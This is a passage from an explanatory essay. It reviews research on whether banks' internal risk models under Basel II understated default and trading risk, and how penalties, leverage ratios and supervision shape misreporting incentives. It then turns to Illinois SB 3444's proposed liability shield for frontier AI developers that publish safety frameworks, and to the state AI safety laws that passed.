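| Up to 0.12% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.12% to 0.39% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.39% to 1.14% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

In total, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%. The group with the lowest PDs accounted for €24.4 billion of this because its PDs were furthest from actual default rates, it had the most unsecured lending, and the capital formula is steepest at low PDs.

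The 76% increase is much larger than the 12.5% to 17.5% from the same-company comparison because it includes every reason why defaults might exceed a PD, such as a recession or an honest mistake. The same-company comparison measures only how far banks' PDs fell below other banks' PDs for the same company.

Sorting loans by their reported PD also makes the shortfall look larger. Suppose a bank lends €1 billion to companies that all have a true PD of 0.5%. Through random error, it gives half of them a PD of 0.25% and the other half 0.75%. Its average PD is correct, but the companies in the low group default twice as often as it predicted. Its capital requirement is about €53 million. Using actual default rates would raise that by about 5%, to €55.7 million, even though the bank's estimates were unbiased.

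Random error cannot explain the whole German result. With random error alone, the group with high PDs would have defaulted less often than predicted, but defaults exceeded PDs in all four groups. Still, the 76% is best read as the total shortfall in those years, and the same-company gap of 12.5% to 17.5% is a better estimate of the capital incentive's effect. That range may be a little low, because it applies to a company with the median PD and the effect is larger for safer borrowers.

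### Banks with the most to gain

If the capital requirement was the cause, the gap should be widest where banks gained most from a low PD. Several of the German results fit this. For example, the gap between the two sets of PDs was modestly larger, by about 7%, for relatively safe companies (those at the 25th percentile of PDs) than for relatively risky ones (at the 75th).

Among loans on internal ratings, banks with less capital gave the same company a lower probability of default (PD) than banks with more capital did in the same year. PDs were far below actual default rates at banks with capital ratios below 9.9%, but above actual rates at banks with ratios above 16.7%. PDs were also lower at banks that depended more on lending for their income.

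The evidence on the advanced IRB approach is weaker. Loans under the advanced approach had lower risk weights than loans under the foundation approach, but higher losses. Their PDs, though, were not consistently further from actual default rates. In the last three years of the study, the gap between PDs and defaults was larger under the foundation approach, where the PD was the only number a bank could lower. Most of the differences were statistically insignificant in the strictest comparisons.

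Among banks that used internal ratings, larger banks understated default probabilities less than smaller ones. Behn and colleagues had no firm expectation about the effect of size, and suggested that large banks might have had other ways to reduce their capital requirements.

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) found the same link with bank capital in US data. It compared the PDs that 15 very large banks reported for syndicated loans, the kind of shared loan regulators had used to check QIS 4. The data covered 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, the study measured how far each bank's PD was from the median PD reported for that loan. On average, one bank's PDs were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it.

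Banks with less capital tended to estimate lower probabilities of default (PDs). A Tier 1 ratio one percentage point lower went with PDs 0.07 points lower on average. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap in PDs between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached about one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by a third. This finding is harder to dismiss because lower PDs reduce a bank's risk-weighted assets and so raise its reported capital ratio. On its own, that effect would make low PDs go with high capital ratios, the opposite of what the study found.

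Plosser and Santos found that the link also held within the same bank over time, so lasting differences in how cautious banks are cannot fully explain it. The link was at least as strong among new loans at the banks that had arranged them. Those banks had less freedom to choose their loans, so the link did not arise only because banks with little capital joined loans they felt optimistic about. It was also stronger for privately owned companies, about which outsiders know less. Unlike the German study, this one found a larger effect for riskier borrowers, perhaps because a bank has to lower a high PD by more to save the same amount of capital.

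The US study has two limits. It compared banks with one another and not with later defaults, so the banks with low PDs could have been right. Some of the 15 banks were also still in a trial period, when their PDs did not yet determine their capital requirements, and the Collins Amendment restricted what US banks could gain afterwards. That may be why the link with capital was statistically significant for US banks on only one of the study's two measures of capital, but on both for foreign banks.

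Other research on syndicated loans found less bias in PDs. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large US banks and found that their PDs for the same loans differed widely, but only a few banks' PDs were consistently high or low, so the differences mostly cancel out over a whole portfolio. Many of the banks did differ consistently in their LGDs, and Firestone and Rezende calculated that this had a significant effect on minimum capital. Plosser and Santos, by contrast, found no clear link between a bank's LGDs and its capital. Together, the US studies give more support to a bias in PDs at banks short of capital than to a general bias among large banks.

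### Trading losses as a test

It can take years to find out whether an estimated default probability of 0.1% was too low. Errors in trading models can be detected much sooner. A bank using such a model reports its value-at-risk, here the daily loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100, and regulators set its capital for trading as a multiple of that figure. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if the bank's estimates are accurate, its losses should exceed its value-at-risk 0.63 times per quarter on average, however risky its trading is.

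Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these breaches at some of the largest banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. Their main sample of 497 quarterly observations averaged 0.54 breaches, so the banks did not understate their risks over the period as a whole. They were very cautious from 2002 to 2006, with only 0.09 breaches per quarter, but from 2007 to 2009 the average was 1.52, more than twice what it should have been.

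A market crash would cause breaches even at an honest bank. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reported a more recent dispute, in which JP Morgan had to hold more capital after too many breaches and bankers blamed market swings caused by tariffs. To distinguish dishonesty from market shocks, Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, after allowing for market-wide shocks and lasting differences between banks. The effect was stronger at banks with larger trading businesses and in periods of financial stress.

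Regulators' penalties provided another test. A bank with up to four breaches in a year pays no penalty. With five or more, it faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital multiple, so a bank that has just reached five has already incurred part of the penalty for further breaches. Banks just above this threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues doubted that worse models explained the difference, because model quality was unlikely to change so sharply between four breaches and five.

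Some evidence on trading models suggests that banks do not always seek lower capital requirements. Sizova found that banks were slightly more likely to report switching to a model that raised their requirement than to one that lowered it. Yet the new models were followed by worse results, and after a change in US rules meant to capture market risk better, banks reported lower risk and understated it more often.

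Banks short of capital can also raise their capital ratios without changing their risk estimates. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2020), in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, studied European banks that had to meet higher capital requirements in 2011. These banks used their discretion over what counted as regulatory capital to report higher ratios, without a matching increase in book equity or any reduction in risk. This makes it less surprising that banks short of capital would also use their discretion over probabilities of default (PDs), though the study is not evidence about PDs themselves.

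### Safer loans, short records and bad years

The lower PDs in Germany don't seem to be the result of banks moving their safest loans to internal ratings first, because the loans they moved defaulted more often than the rest. Comparing PDs for the same company also avoids this problem, since the borrower is the same in both cases.

This explanation is harder to rule out in international data. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) tracks 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. After a bank won approval for internal ratings, its risk-weighted assets fell by 2.9 percentage points as a share of total assets. For the average bank, that would raise the capital ratio from about 10.6% to 11.2%. But regulators had intended adopters to need less capital, so a fall on approval is not in itself a sign of bias. When the analysis allowed for different types of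 loan, using a smaller sample of 148 observations, the average fall was no longer statistically significant.

The fall in reported risk was larger at banks with little capital, and for them it remained even after allowing for types of loan. It was smaller in countries with stronger external audits and larger where supervisors had many banks on internal ratings to oversee. A change in lending would not obviously produce this pattern. Mariathasan and Merrouche also found that, among banks that later failed or needed a rescue, reported risk rose beforehand at those not yet on internal ratings, as it should, but not at those that had switched.

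Reported risk continued to fall for years afterwards. *Back to the Roots of Internal Credit Risk Models* (Böhnke, Ongena and colleagues, 2021) examined 52 European banks that adopted internal ratings. Their average risk-weighted assets fell from 49.8% of total assets in 2007 to 35.5% in 2019. The share fell more steeply in countries with lax regulation, while in countries with strict supervision it stayed fairly stable after the switch and later rose. Some of the decline could reflect safer assets, but Böhnke and colleagues concluded that the reported figures understated the banks' actual risk, especially in high-risk countries.

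Short records could also make PDs too low if a bank's data came mainly from good years. This could explain some errors, but it fits the German gap poorly. Supervisors held back portfolios with too little data, so the loans on internal ratings should have had better records. Yet the PDs for the loans still waiting for approval were closer to actual defaults.

The German data also include the recession that followed the financial crisis. A PD is meant to reflect the long-run default rate, so defaults above the PD would be normal in 2008 and 2009. But the German economy recovered after early 2009, and PDs on the internal-ratings loans were still too low. In 2010 they averaged 1.99%, while 2.30% of the loans defaulted. In the same years, the same 45 banks did not underestimate defaults on their other loans.

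Banks may also have chosen which models to submit first. If a bank had ten models, some too optimistic and some too pessimistic by accident, it would save the most capital by seeking early approval for the optimistic ones. The incentive to save capital would then make PDs too low even if no bank changed an estimate. Behn and colleagues thought this was difficult because supervisors decided the pace and tested each model against past defaults. They also found that most of the error came from loans made after the reform, whereas a model that was optimistic from the start should have been wrong about older loans too.

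Banks can also disagree honestly about a borrower because one has information that another lacks. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, used confidential US data on banks' PDs for the same loan and linked their disagreement to differences in credit models and private information as well as to incentives. This complicates studies that compare banks only with one another. *Capital adequacy and hidden risk*, by Mariathasan and Merrouche, cited a 2013 European Banking Authority finding that fundamentals could not explain almost 30% of the variation in risk weights across 89 banks. The unexplained variation could include bias, honest disagreement and error.

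The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) used supervisory data on more than 100 major banks and found that most of the variation in their average risk weights came from the different assets they held, as the rules intended. The Committee also asked 32 international banks to assess the risk of lending to the same governments, banks and companies. They largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10%, these differences could move the reported ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction, although most banks fell within a narrower range.

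This exercise had no defaults to compare the banks' estimates with, so it could not have revealed whether all 32 banks had underestimated their risks. But it does show that banks did not all use their discretion to the same extent. Their estimates agreed most for companies and least for governments, which rarely default. Scarce data would produce both high and low outliers, and the Basel Committee found both.

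None of these explanations accounts for the German gap as well as the capital incentive does. There is good evidence that, between 2008 and 2012, German banks using internal ratings estimated PDs about a quarter lower than they otherwise would have for corporate loans of at least €1.5 million. For large banks elsewhere, the evidence supports a bias at those with little capital, but it doesn't give one reliable figure for the size of that bias. The German data do not cover mortgages or credit cards, and mortgages had produced some of the largest reductions in QIS 4.

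### What supervisors could see

An error of a quarter is hard to catch in a bank's yearly comparison of its PDs with actual defaults. If a bank reports a PD of 0.38% for 1,000 companies whose true PD is 0.5%, it would expect about four defaults a year and have five on average. In some years it would have three or fewer by luck. The bank would need about 10,000 companies before the typical excess of defaults reached twice the normal random variation, and more if defaults tended to cluster.

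Behn and colleagues could detect the error because they had nearly 238,000 annual observations of loans on internal ratings, across all 45 banks. Supervisors assessed one model at a time and had hundreds to check. They also did not see the loans' interest rates, so they could not compare what a bank charged a company with the probability of default it reported.

European supervision later became more intensive. In 2017 the European Central Bank, which by then supervised many of the German banks in the study, began its Targeted Review of Internal Models. According to Behn and colleagues, it involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff. The review was meant to ensure that already approved models complied with the rules. This differs from testing whether PDs were too low on average, because the rules allowed more than one acceptable estimate.

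### Were the low estimates deliberate?

The interest rates German banks charged are the best evidence that they knew about the risk. Rates averaged 8.8% on loans with internal ratings and 7.9% on the others. Internally rated loans also had higher rates when the comparison was limited to the same company in the same year. A bank that believed a company was safer would normally charge it less, so Behn and colleagues concluded that the banks knew of risks they left out of their estimated probabilities of default (PDs).

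This evidence has weaknesses. The register did not record interest rates, so the study estimated them from repayments and company accounts. It could do so for only 11,759 observations, about 4% of the total, though the estimates closely matched actual rates in a small sample. A bank may also charge more because a borrower has few alternatives, rather than because it expects a default.

Plosser and Santos found a similar disconnect in the United States. At banks with little capital, PDs explained less of the variation in loan interest rates than at other banks. These banks seem to have priced loans using information that their PDs didn't include.

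Behn and colleagues followed companies whose loans at the same bank moved from the standardised approach to internal ratings, and compared their PDs before and after the bank reassessed them. They found no significant change. Lowering the PDs of existing borrowers once they began to affect capital requirements would have been the obvious way for banks to falsify their ratings to save capital.

The errors were concentrated in new lending. The study compared internally rated loans made in the 12 months after Basel II took effect in Germany in 2007 with those made in the 12 months before. Two years later, defaults exceeded the banks' estimated probabilities of default (PDs) by 0.8 percentage points more on the newer loans. A year after that, the difference was about one point. Loans still on the standardised approach showed no such difference.

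This pattern has at least two possible explanations. One is that banks understated risk where supervisors were least likely to notice. A sudden drop in the PDs of existing borrowers would have attracted attention, but a new loan has no earlier rating to compare with. Banks could not change an approved model without permission, but they still chose some of its inputs. Suppose a loan officer hears that a company may lose its largest customer. If the officer leaves this out of the rating, the PD will be too low, even though every figure from the company's accounts is correct.

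The other explanation is that recorded PDs were too low without any bank intending it. Suppose three banks honestly estimate a company's PD at 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.7%, and the true figure is 0.5%. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital for the loan, so it can make the best offer and win the business. The register then shows a PD of 0.3%. Over many loans, recorded PDs become too low even though the banks' estimates were right on average. Lending patterns fit this explanation, because banks that adopted internal ratings increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, with the largest increases to companies with low PDs. The interest rates fit it less well, since a bank that won business through honest optimism should have charged less.

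A third explanation is that the rules were at fault rather than the incentive. Supervisors discouraged loan officers from overriding a model too often, so PDs may have become outdated while interest rates reflected newer information. Behn and colleagues doubted this because the mismatch between risk weights and losses was larger under the advanced approach, where banks had more freedom. But most of those differences were not statistically significant in the strictest tests, so rigid rules could still be part of the explanation.

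Research on trading models shows more clearly the choices banks made. Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's equity was low, its value-at-risk responded less to recent market swings, as if the bank had given them less weight. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected details of banks' trading models by hand. They found that reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method, holding period and length of the data, and that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. Banks make such choices deliberately, but they can usually give a technical reason for them.

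The case that banks responded to the capital incentive is therefore much stronger than the case that they lied. Behn and colleagues said they were not alleging fraud. A bank's PDs could have been a quarter too low because it chose lenient methods, left out bad news and won the loans it was most optimistic about, even if nobody entered a number they knew to be false.

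## When does a reward for low risk estimates produce them?

An incentive like the German banks' can arise wherever people estimate their own risk and gain from a low estimate. A driver might tell her insurer that she expects to drive 8,000 miles next year because the premium is lower than for 12,000. If she then drives 12,000, the insurer can't easily tell whether she lied, was too optimistic, or changed jobs. How tempted she is to understate her mileage depends on the size of the discount, whether the insurer checks the odometer, and what it does if the reading is higher than she estimated.

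### Gain, detection and penalty

Suppose a company knows its true risk and cares only about money. Understating the risk pays when

G > p × F

where G is what the company gains in a year from the low estimate, p is the chance that someone detects the understatement that year, and F is the penalty if they do.

Suppose a bank has €10 billion of corporate loans with a true PD of 1%. If it reports 0.5%, the IRB formula requires about €182 million less capital. If capital costs the bank 5% a year more than debt (rather than the 6% assumed earlier), G is about €9.1 million. With a 10% chance of detection each year, understating is profitable unless the penalty is more than €91 million.

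| Chance of detection in a year | Penalty at which the bank breaks even (€ million) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18 |
| 10% | 91 |
| 2% | 455 |
| 1% | 910 |

At a reported PD of 0.5%, the bank needs only €557 million of capital for these loans. If the chance of detection is 1%, a penalty large enough to deter the bank from understating the PD would therefore exceed all of that capital.

If the supervisor responds to detection only by correcting the PD, understating it costs the bank nothing. The bank loses only future savings that an honest bank would never have had. At a 10% chance of detection each year, the understatement would last ten years on average and save €91 million in total. Making the bank repay its past savings would help, but some banks would never be caught. If the loans last five years, the bank has a 59% chance of avoiding detection throughout.

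The penalty should also grow with the understatement. Suppose the fine is always €95 million. With a 10% chance of detection, it costs the bank €9.5 million a year on average, just enough to deter it from halving the PD. But if the bank reports a PD of 0.25%, it saves about €17 million a year for the same expected fine. Unless the larger understatement is much easier to detect, the bank does better by understating the PD further.

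Sizova (2022), in *Banks’ Next Top Model*, derived a general version of this rule for trading risk. In her model, a bank knows the probability that its investment will fail, reports a probability to the regulator, and pays a penalty only if the investment fails. The bank tells the truth if any small reduction in the reported risk adds as much to its expected penalty as it saves in capital. The penalty must therefore be largest for the banks that reported the lowest risk. The penalty can be smaller for more risk-averse banks.

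The actual penalties for trading models were up to a third more capital and possibly an order to revise the model. Sizova concluded from data on 17 banks that these penalties were too weak, as if regulators had thought banks were more risk-averse than they really were. Basel III, the next version of the international rules, then halved the extra capital.

Many people would refuse to report a number they knew to be false, even if it paid. Their reluctance works like an additional penalty, but it offers less protection when several numbers are defensible.

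### Bias without a false statement

Suppose a bank builds three equally defensible models of the same loans. Each is correct on average but has a random error, with a standard deviation of 20% of the true PD. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of the three estimates will be about 17% below the truth on average. (The lowest of three such draws is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean.)

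If the true probability of default is 1%, a bank that always uses the lowest estimate would typically report about 0.83%. On €10 billion of loans, the bank would need nearly €50 million less capital. It would have said nothing false, and a supervisor who examined the chosen model would find nothing wrong with it.

The average understatement is 11% with two models and 31% with ten. It also grows in proportion to the errors, so three models with errors of 40% would give an average understatement of 34%. Models built from the same data tend to make similar mistakes, so their estimates differ less. If the errors of the three original models had a correlation of 0.5, the understatement would fall to 12%.

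A bank can produce a similar bias without comparing models. An analyst who gets a surprisingly high PD may look for mistakes and rebuild the model, while one who gets a low PD may see no reason to. Suppose the analyst rebuilds the model whenever the first estimate is above the truth, and then keeps the second estimate whatever it is. With the same 20% errors, the PDs would be 8% too low on average, even if every correction were honest.

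Behn and colleagues compared their German results to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. Larger fines would do little to reduce the bias in these examples, because there is no false statement to detect. Limiting the bank's choice of method would help more. The bank could commit to a method before seeing the results, or report the average of all three models, which has no bias and a typical error of about 12%.

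Under the same assumptions, a company that asks three honest outside firms for an estimate and submits the lowest will understate its risk by 17%. If it has to choose a firm in advance, it can still choose one whose methods usually give low results. Firms with lenient methods would then win more business, even if none of them changed its estimate to please a client.

### Charging banks for broken promises

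A regulator could also stop judging banks' estimates and charge banks when those estimates turn out to be wrong. *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (Kupiec and O'Brien, 1997), by two Federal Reserve economists, analyses such a scheme for trading losses. A bank names the most it will lose on trading over a set period and holds that amount as capital. If it loses more, it pays a penalty for each dollar of excess loss.

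Suppose an extra dollar of capital costs the bank 1.25 cents a quarter, and the fine is $1.25 per dollar of excess loss. By committing one more dollar, the bank pays 1.25 cents and avoids a $1.25 fine if its losses exceed the commitment. This is worth doing if the chance of such a loss is above 1%. A bank that minimises its costs will therefore choose the loss it expects to exceed in one quarter out of 100. The regulator can set that probability through the fine, without knowing how risky the bank's trading is, and the bank gains nothing by pretending to be safer.

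The scheme was attractive because regulators were poor at checking models. The Federal Reserve's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995), which asked for public comments on the idea, warned that tests against past losses could easily miss a model that substantially underestimated risk. A bank's managers would also know things that no model included, such as how quickly they could sell a losing position.

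But a bank pays the fine only if it survives. Kupiec and O'Brien gave the example of a bank with $200 of insured deposits. Without the scheme, the bank does best by paying out all its equity to shareholders and putting $68 into risky securities. The government's guarantee of its deposits is then worth $9.41, far more than the $1.93 the bank pays for deposit insurance. A fine of $1 per dollar of excess loss doesn't change the bank's strategy. With a $2 fine, the bank keeps $27 of equity and buys no risky securities, and the value of the guarantee falls to $1.15.

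No fine would be large enough to deter some banks. If a bank has no profitable loans to protect and can buy securities of unlimited risk, its best strategy may be to "go for broke", because it keeps the winnings if the gamble succeeds and has nothing left to pay a fine with if the gamble fails. For this reason, the Federal Reserve asked whether it should limit the scheme to well-capitalised banks.

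The Federal Reserve also wanted banks to be reasonably certain that it would impose the penalties, but with the right to suspend them after extreme market movements. Banks are most likely to exceed their limits in a crash, which is also when fining them all would be most dangerous. But if banks expect leniency in a crash, they have less reason to prepare for one.

Even a fine that the bank can afford may not affect the managers who choose the risks. Daripa and Varotto (1998) pointed out in *Value at Risk and Precommitment* that the shareholders pay the fine, and that a bank usually can't give a manager a negative salary. Shareholders can design pay to control a manager who cares only about money, but a manager who wants to become a star trader is harder to control, and strict limits would also prevent some profitable trades. Shareholders may therefore knowingly accept some chance of a very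 large loss.

Daripa and Varotto suggested putting a bank on fixed capital rules for several periods after it exceeded its limit. The prospect of losing some freedom to take risks might deter managers who enjoyed taking them, provided they expected to still be working at the bank. The pre-commitment scheme never became a rule.

### When a failed bank can't pay

Supervisors could require a bank to hold more capital from the start if it couldn't afford the penalty after a large loss. Blum (2008) showed in *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction* that when supervisors have limited ability to identify or punish dishonest banks, a minimum amount of capital that doesn't depend on reported risk may be needed to make banks report truthfully.

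For example, suppose the rules require €70 million of capital from a risky bank and €30 million from a safe one. A risky bank that claims to be safe can hold €40 million less capital. If it then loses €40 million, its owners lose only their €30 million, others bear the remaining €10 million, and the bank has nothing left to pay a fine. If a leverage ratio requires at least €50 million from every bank, the same lie reduces the bank's capital by only €20 million. After a €40 million loss, which its owners bear in full, the bank still has €10 million to pay a fine.

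A later model, *Optimal Leverage Ratio and Capital Requirements with Limited Regulatory Power* (2016), also found that a leverage ratio could make up for weak supervision and, in the long run, remove the incentive to misreport.

*Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) analyses a case in which a bank knows which of many plausible risk models is correct and the regulator does not. If the regulator can penalise a bank whose losses would have been very unlikely under its chosen model, the bank has a reason to choose the correct one.

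This solution can fail if the models disagree only about extreme losses. Two models might both predict losses of 1% in an ordinary year, but one might put the chance of a 10% loss at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 50. Losses in ordinary years cannot show which model is right. When a 10% loss occurs, a bank that used the optimistic model is likely to be insolvent, because the model allowed it to hold so little capital.

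Colliard considered several ways around this. The government could promise to rescue only those failing banks that had reported high risk. It could require so much capital that every bank would survive to pay its penalty, or reward banks for cautious reports. Without penalties, the best remedy was to make capital requirements depend less on the reported risk. If halving the PD on our bank's loans saved €91 million of capital instead of €182 million, the penalty needed to deter it would also halve. But safe banks would then need more capital than their risks justified, or risky banks would need less than theirs did.

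A leverage ratio reduces the saving only for banks that report the lowest risk. In Colliard's model, it makes the safest banks lend less, which raises interest rates on loans. Extra lending then becomes more profitable for riskier banks that the ratio does not yet constrain, and they can lend more by reporting lower risk. The ratio could therefore lead more banks to choose optimistic models. Colliard thought Blum reached a different conclusion because Blum considered only two types of bank and two levels of loss. With two types, a leverage ratio is equivalent to a less risk-sensitive requirement.

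Colliard's warning depends on banks finding it costly to raise new equity, since safe banks could otherwise meet the leverage ratio without lending less. It also depends on banks choosing optimistic models deliberately. If their errors are honest, a leverage ratio may be a sensible protection against them. He proposed distinguishing the two by looking at what happens when demand for loans rises, because banks that choose their models strategically should then switch to more optimistic ones, while honest errors should stay the same.

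### How closely should a supervisor look?

A supervisor who could see every model a bank had built would know whether the bank had submitted the lowest risk estimate, but the bank might respond by building fewer models. *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2016) studies a bank that does not yet know its own risks and must decide how much to find out. The regulator uses the information it gets to decide whether to allow an investment, and wants to allow only those worth more than they cost. The bank also wants to make some investments that are worth less than they cost, because its lenders would bear part of the losses.

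In their example, an investment costs $1 and its value depends on which of four equally likely situations the bank is in. A bank with a detailed model learns which situation it is in, while a bank with a rough model learns only whether it is in the worst one.

| Situation | Net value of the investment | Gain to the bank's owners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.80 | −$0.17 |
| 2 | −$0.20 | +$0.22 |
| 3 | −$0.20 | −$0.08 |
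| 4 | +$0.60 | +$0.60 |

Suppose the regulator sees everything. If the bank builds the detailed model, the regulator allows the investment only in situation 4, and the owners gain 15 cents on average. If the bank builds only the rough model, the regulator allows the investment in situations 2, 3 and 4, because the investment is worthwhile on average across the three. The owners then gain 18.5 cents, so the bank builds only the rough model. The average net value of its investments is 5 cents.

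If the regulator agrees not to look at the detailed model, the bank builds both models and shows the regulator only the rough one. The bank uses the detailed model privately to avoid investing in situation 3, where the investment would hurt its owners too. The average net value rises to 10 cents, so the regulator does better by not seeing the detailed model.

The result reverses if the bank has $0.80 of debt instead of $1. Its owners bear more of the losses and gain more from the detailed model, even when the regulator sees it. With full monitoring, the bank invests only in situation 4, and the average net value is 15 cents. More generally, Leitner and Yilmaz found that full monitoring is best when the bank gains either a great deal or very little from better information. In the first case it will produce the information even if fully monitored, and in the second it would produce it only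 if the regulator monitored very little.

Leitner and Yilmaz assume that a bank can hide a risk model but not falsify its results, and that the regulator can keep a promise not to look. A bank that needs accurate default probabilities to price its loans has a strong reason to build good models, which strengthens the case for close monitoring. But the problem could arise wherever an approval depends on the applicant's own research, and they give new drugs as one example.

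A supervisor may also find it hard to keep a promise to audit. If every bank told the truth, an expensive audit would find nothing, so the supervisor would have no reason to do one. But if it stopped auditing, risky banks could lie without being caught. *Regulatory Practices and the Impossibility to Extract Truthful Risk Information* models a regulator that decides whether to audit only after it receives a report. An audit always reveals the truth, and a bank caught lying loses all its profits. Even so, when the regulator audits only some of the time, risky banks sometimes misreport. They would report honestly again if the regulator committed in advance to auditing.

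Supervisors may not always want accurate risk estimates. The published version of Colliard's *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* considers a national supervisor that prefers different capital requirements from the ones set internationally. Such a supervisor may tolerate biased models that bring requirements closer to its preference. Whether a supervisor detects biased models therefore depends on its incentives as well as its skill.

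### When to expect biased estimates

Six conditions affect how far a reward is likely to bias a self-assessment:

- Size of the gain: what matters is how much more a company receives for a lower estimate. A fixed reward for taking part gives it no reason to understate its risk, unless a high estimate would cost it the reward.
- Room for judgement: the more defensible answers there are, and the further apart they lie, the more a company can gain without lying.
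- Speed and clarity of outcomes: a trading loss can contradict an estimate the next day, but a rare disaster may not happen for decades, even if the estimate was far too low.
- Chance of detection: someone outside the company needs the data and skill to find an error, and a reason to look for it.
- Penalty: it must take away more than the gain, and the company must still be able to pay it after a disaster. It must also affect the people who make the estimate.
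- Choice of assessor: a company that can shop for an assessor, or replace a strict one, may get a low estimate from people who are entirely honest.

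## What relief have AI laws and bills offered for adopting a safety framework?

By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring the largest frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework. None of these laws provides for approval of a framework in advance or protects a developer from lawsuits in return for having one. Offers of relief have come mainly from bills and a European code of practice. Some of these offers would reward a developer simply for adopting a framework, while others would also give the developer a reason to judge its models less dangerous.

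### The Illinois liability shield

The clearest offer was SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced that February. It would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

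To qualify, a developer had to meet three conditions:

- It had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It had published a safety and security protocol, and had followed it up to the model's release.
- It had published a report at the time of release, summarising its risk assessments and what it had done about any risks it found.

The protocol had to cover the developer's tests, danger thresholds, safeguards and plans for monitoring the model after release. But the developer chose the tests and thresholds itself. It needed to give only an "illustrative summary" of what it might do if a model crossed a threshold, and it could redact trade secrets and other proprietary information. No agency would have reviewed the protocol. The second condition covered only the period before release, so a developer that promised to monitor for misuse and then stopped would not have lost the shield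 for that reason alone.

The shield applied only to the largest harms, such as a cyberattack by an AI agent that destroyed at least $1 billion of property. A developer that met the conditions would owe the victims of such an attack nothing, but if the attack destroyed $900 million of property, the victims could still sue the developer under ordinary law.

If a developer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an incident that causes $10 billion of damage, and that a court would make it pay half the time, SB 3444's liability shield would have been worth about $5 million a year to it. If the chance were 1 in 100, the shield would have been worth $50 million. The bill would therefore have been worth most to developers with the most dangerous models, provided they were not reckless, whereas Basel II gave the most relief to banks that reported the safest loans.

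The bill also contained several ways around its publication conditions. One let a developer skip both documents if it did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated. The new model would have qualified even if the developer had found the earlier one dangerous.

A developer with a comparable protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI, or by signing a testing agreement with a US federal agency. A developer could also qualify by complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework. California already required large developers to publish and follow a framework, so a large developer might have received the Illinois shield just for obeying California law.

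SB 3444 would therefore have given developers a reason to adopt a safety framework, mainly smaller developers that no other law required to publish a full one. The incentive to report low risk was less direct, since the shield was the same size whatever risk a developer reported. But a developer that judged a new model to be much like an old one would have avoided the work of publishing. A developer that reported a grave risk and released the model anyway might also have given victims evidence that it was reckless, and it would then have lost the shield.

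### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stood

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the bill. Anthropic, which makes Claude, publicly opposed it in April 2026, as Wired first reported. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, said that a good transparency law should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and made them liable for certain harms to children.

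OpenAI changed its position in May. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI wrote in testimony to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Transformer obtained the testimony and reported it in *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* Niedermeyer wrote that OpenAI had testified for the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had taken the company's silence about the safe harbour as an endorsement.

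This explanation is hard to reconcile with SB 3444, which did not require anyone to publish a protocol. Publishing was only a condition for the shield, so very little of the bill would have remained without the shield. The bill's sponsor had also called it "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer.

OpenAI had already asked for a different kind of safe harbour in California. In August 2025, while the legislature was considering a frontier AI bill, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. According to *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a post by nomadsvagabonds that is critical of the company, Lehane argued that developers complying with federal and international frameworks should be exempt from the state's rules. The exemption would have relieved them of regulatory duties rather than of liability to victims.

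SB 3444 never left committee. According to the Illinois General Assembly's bill history, *SB3444* (2026), the Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315, a stricter bill that grew out of SB 3261.

### The three laws that passed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

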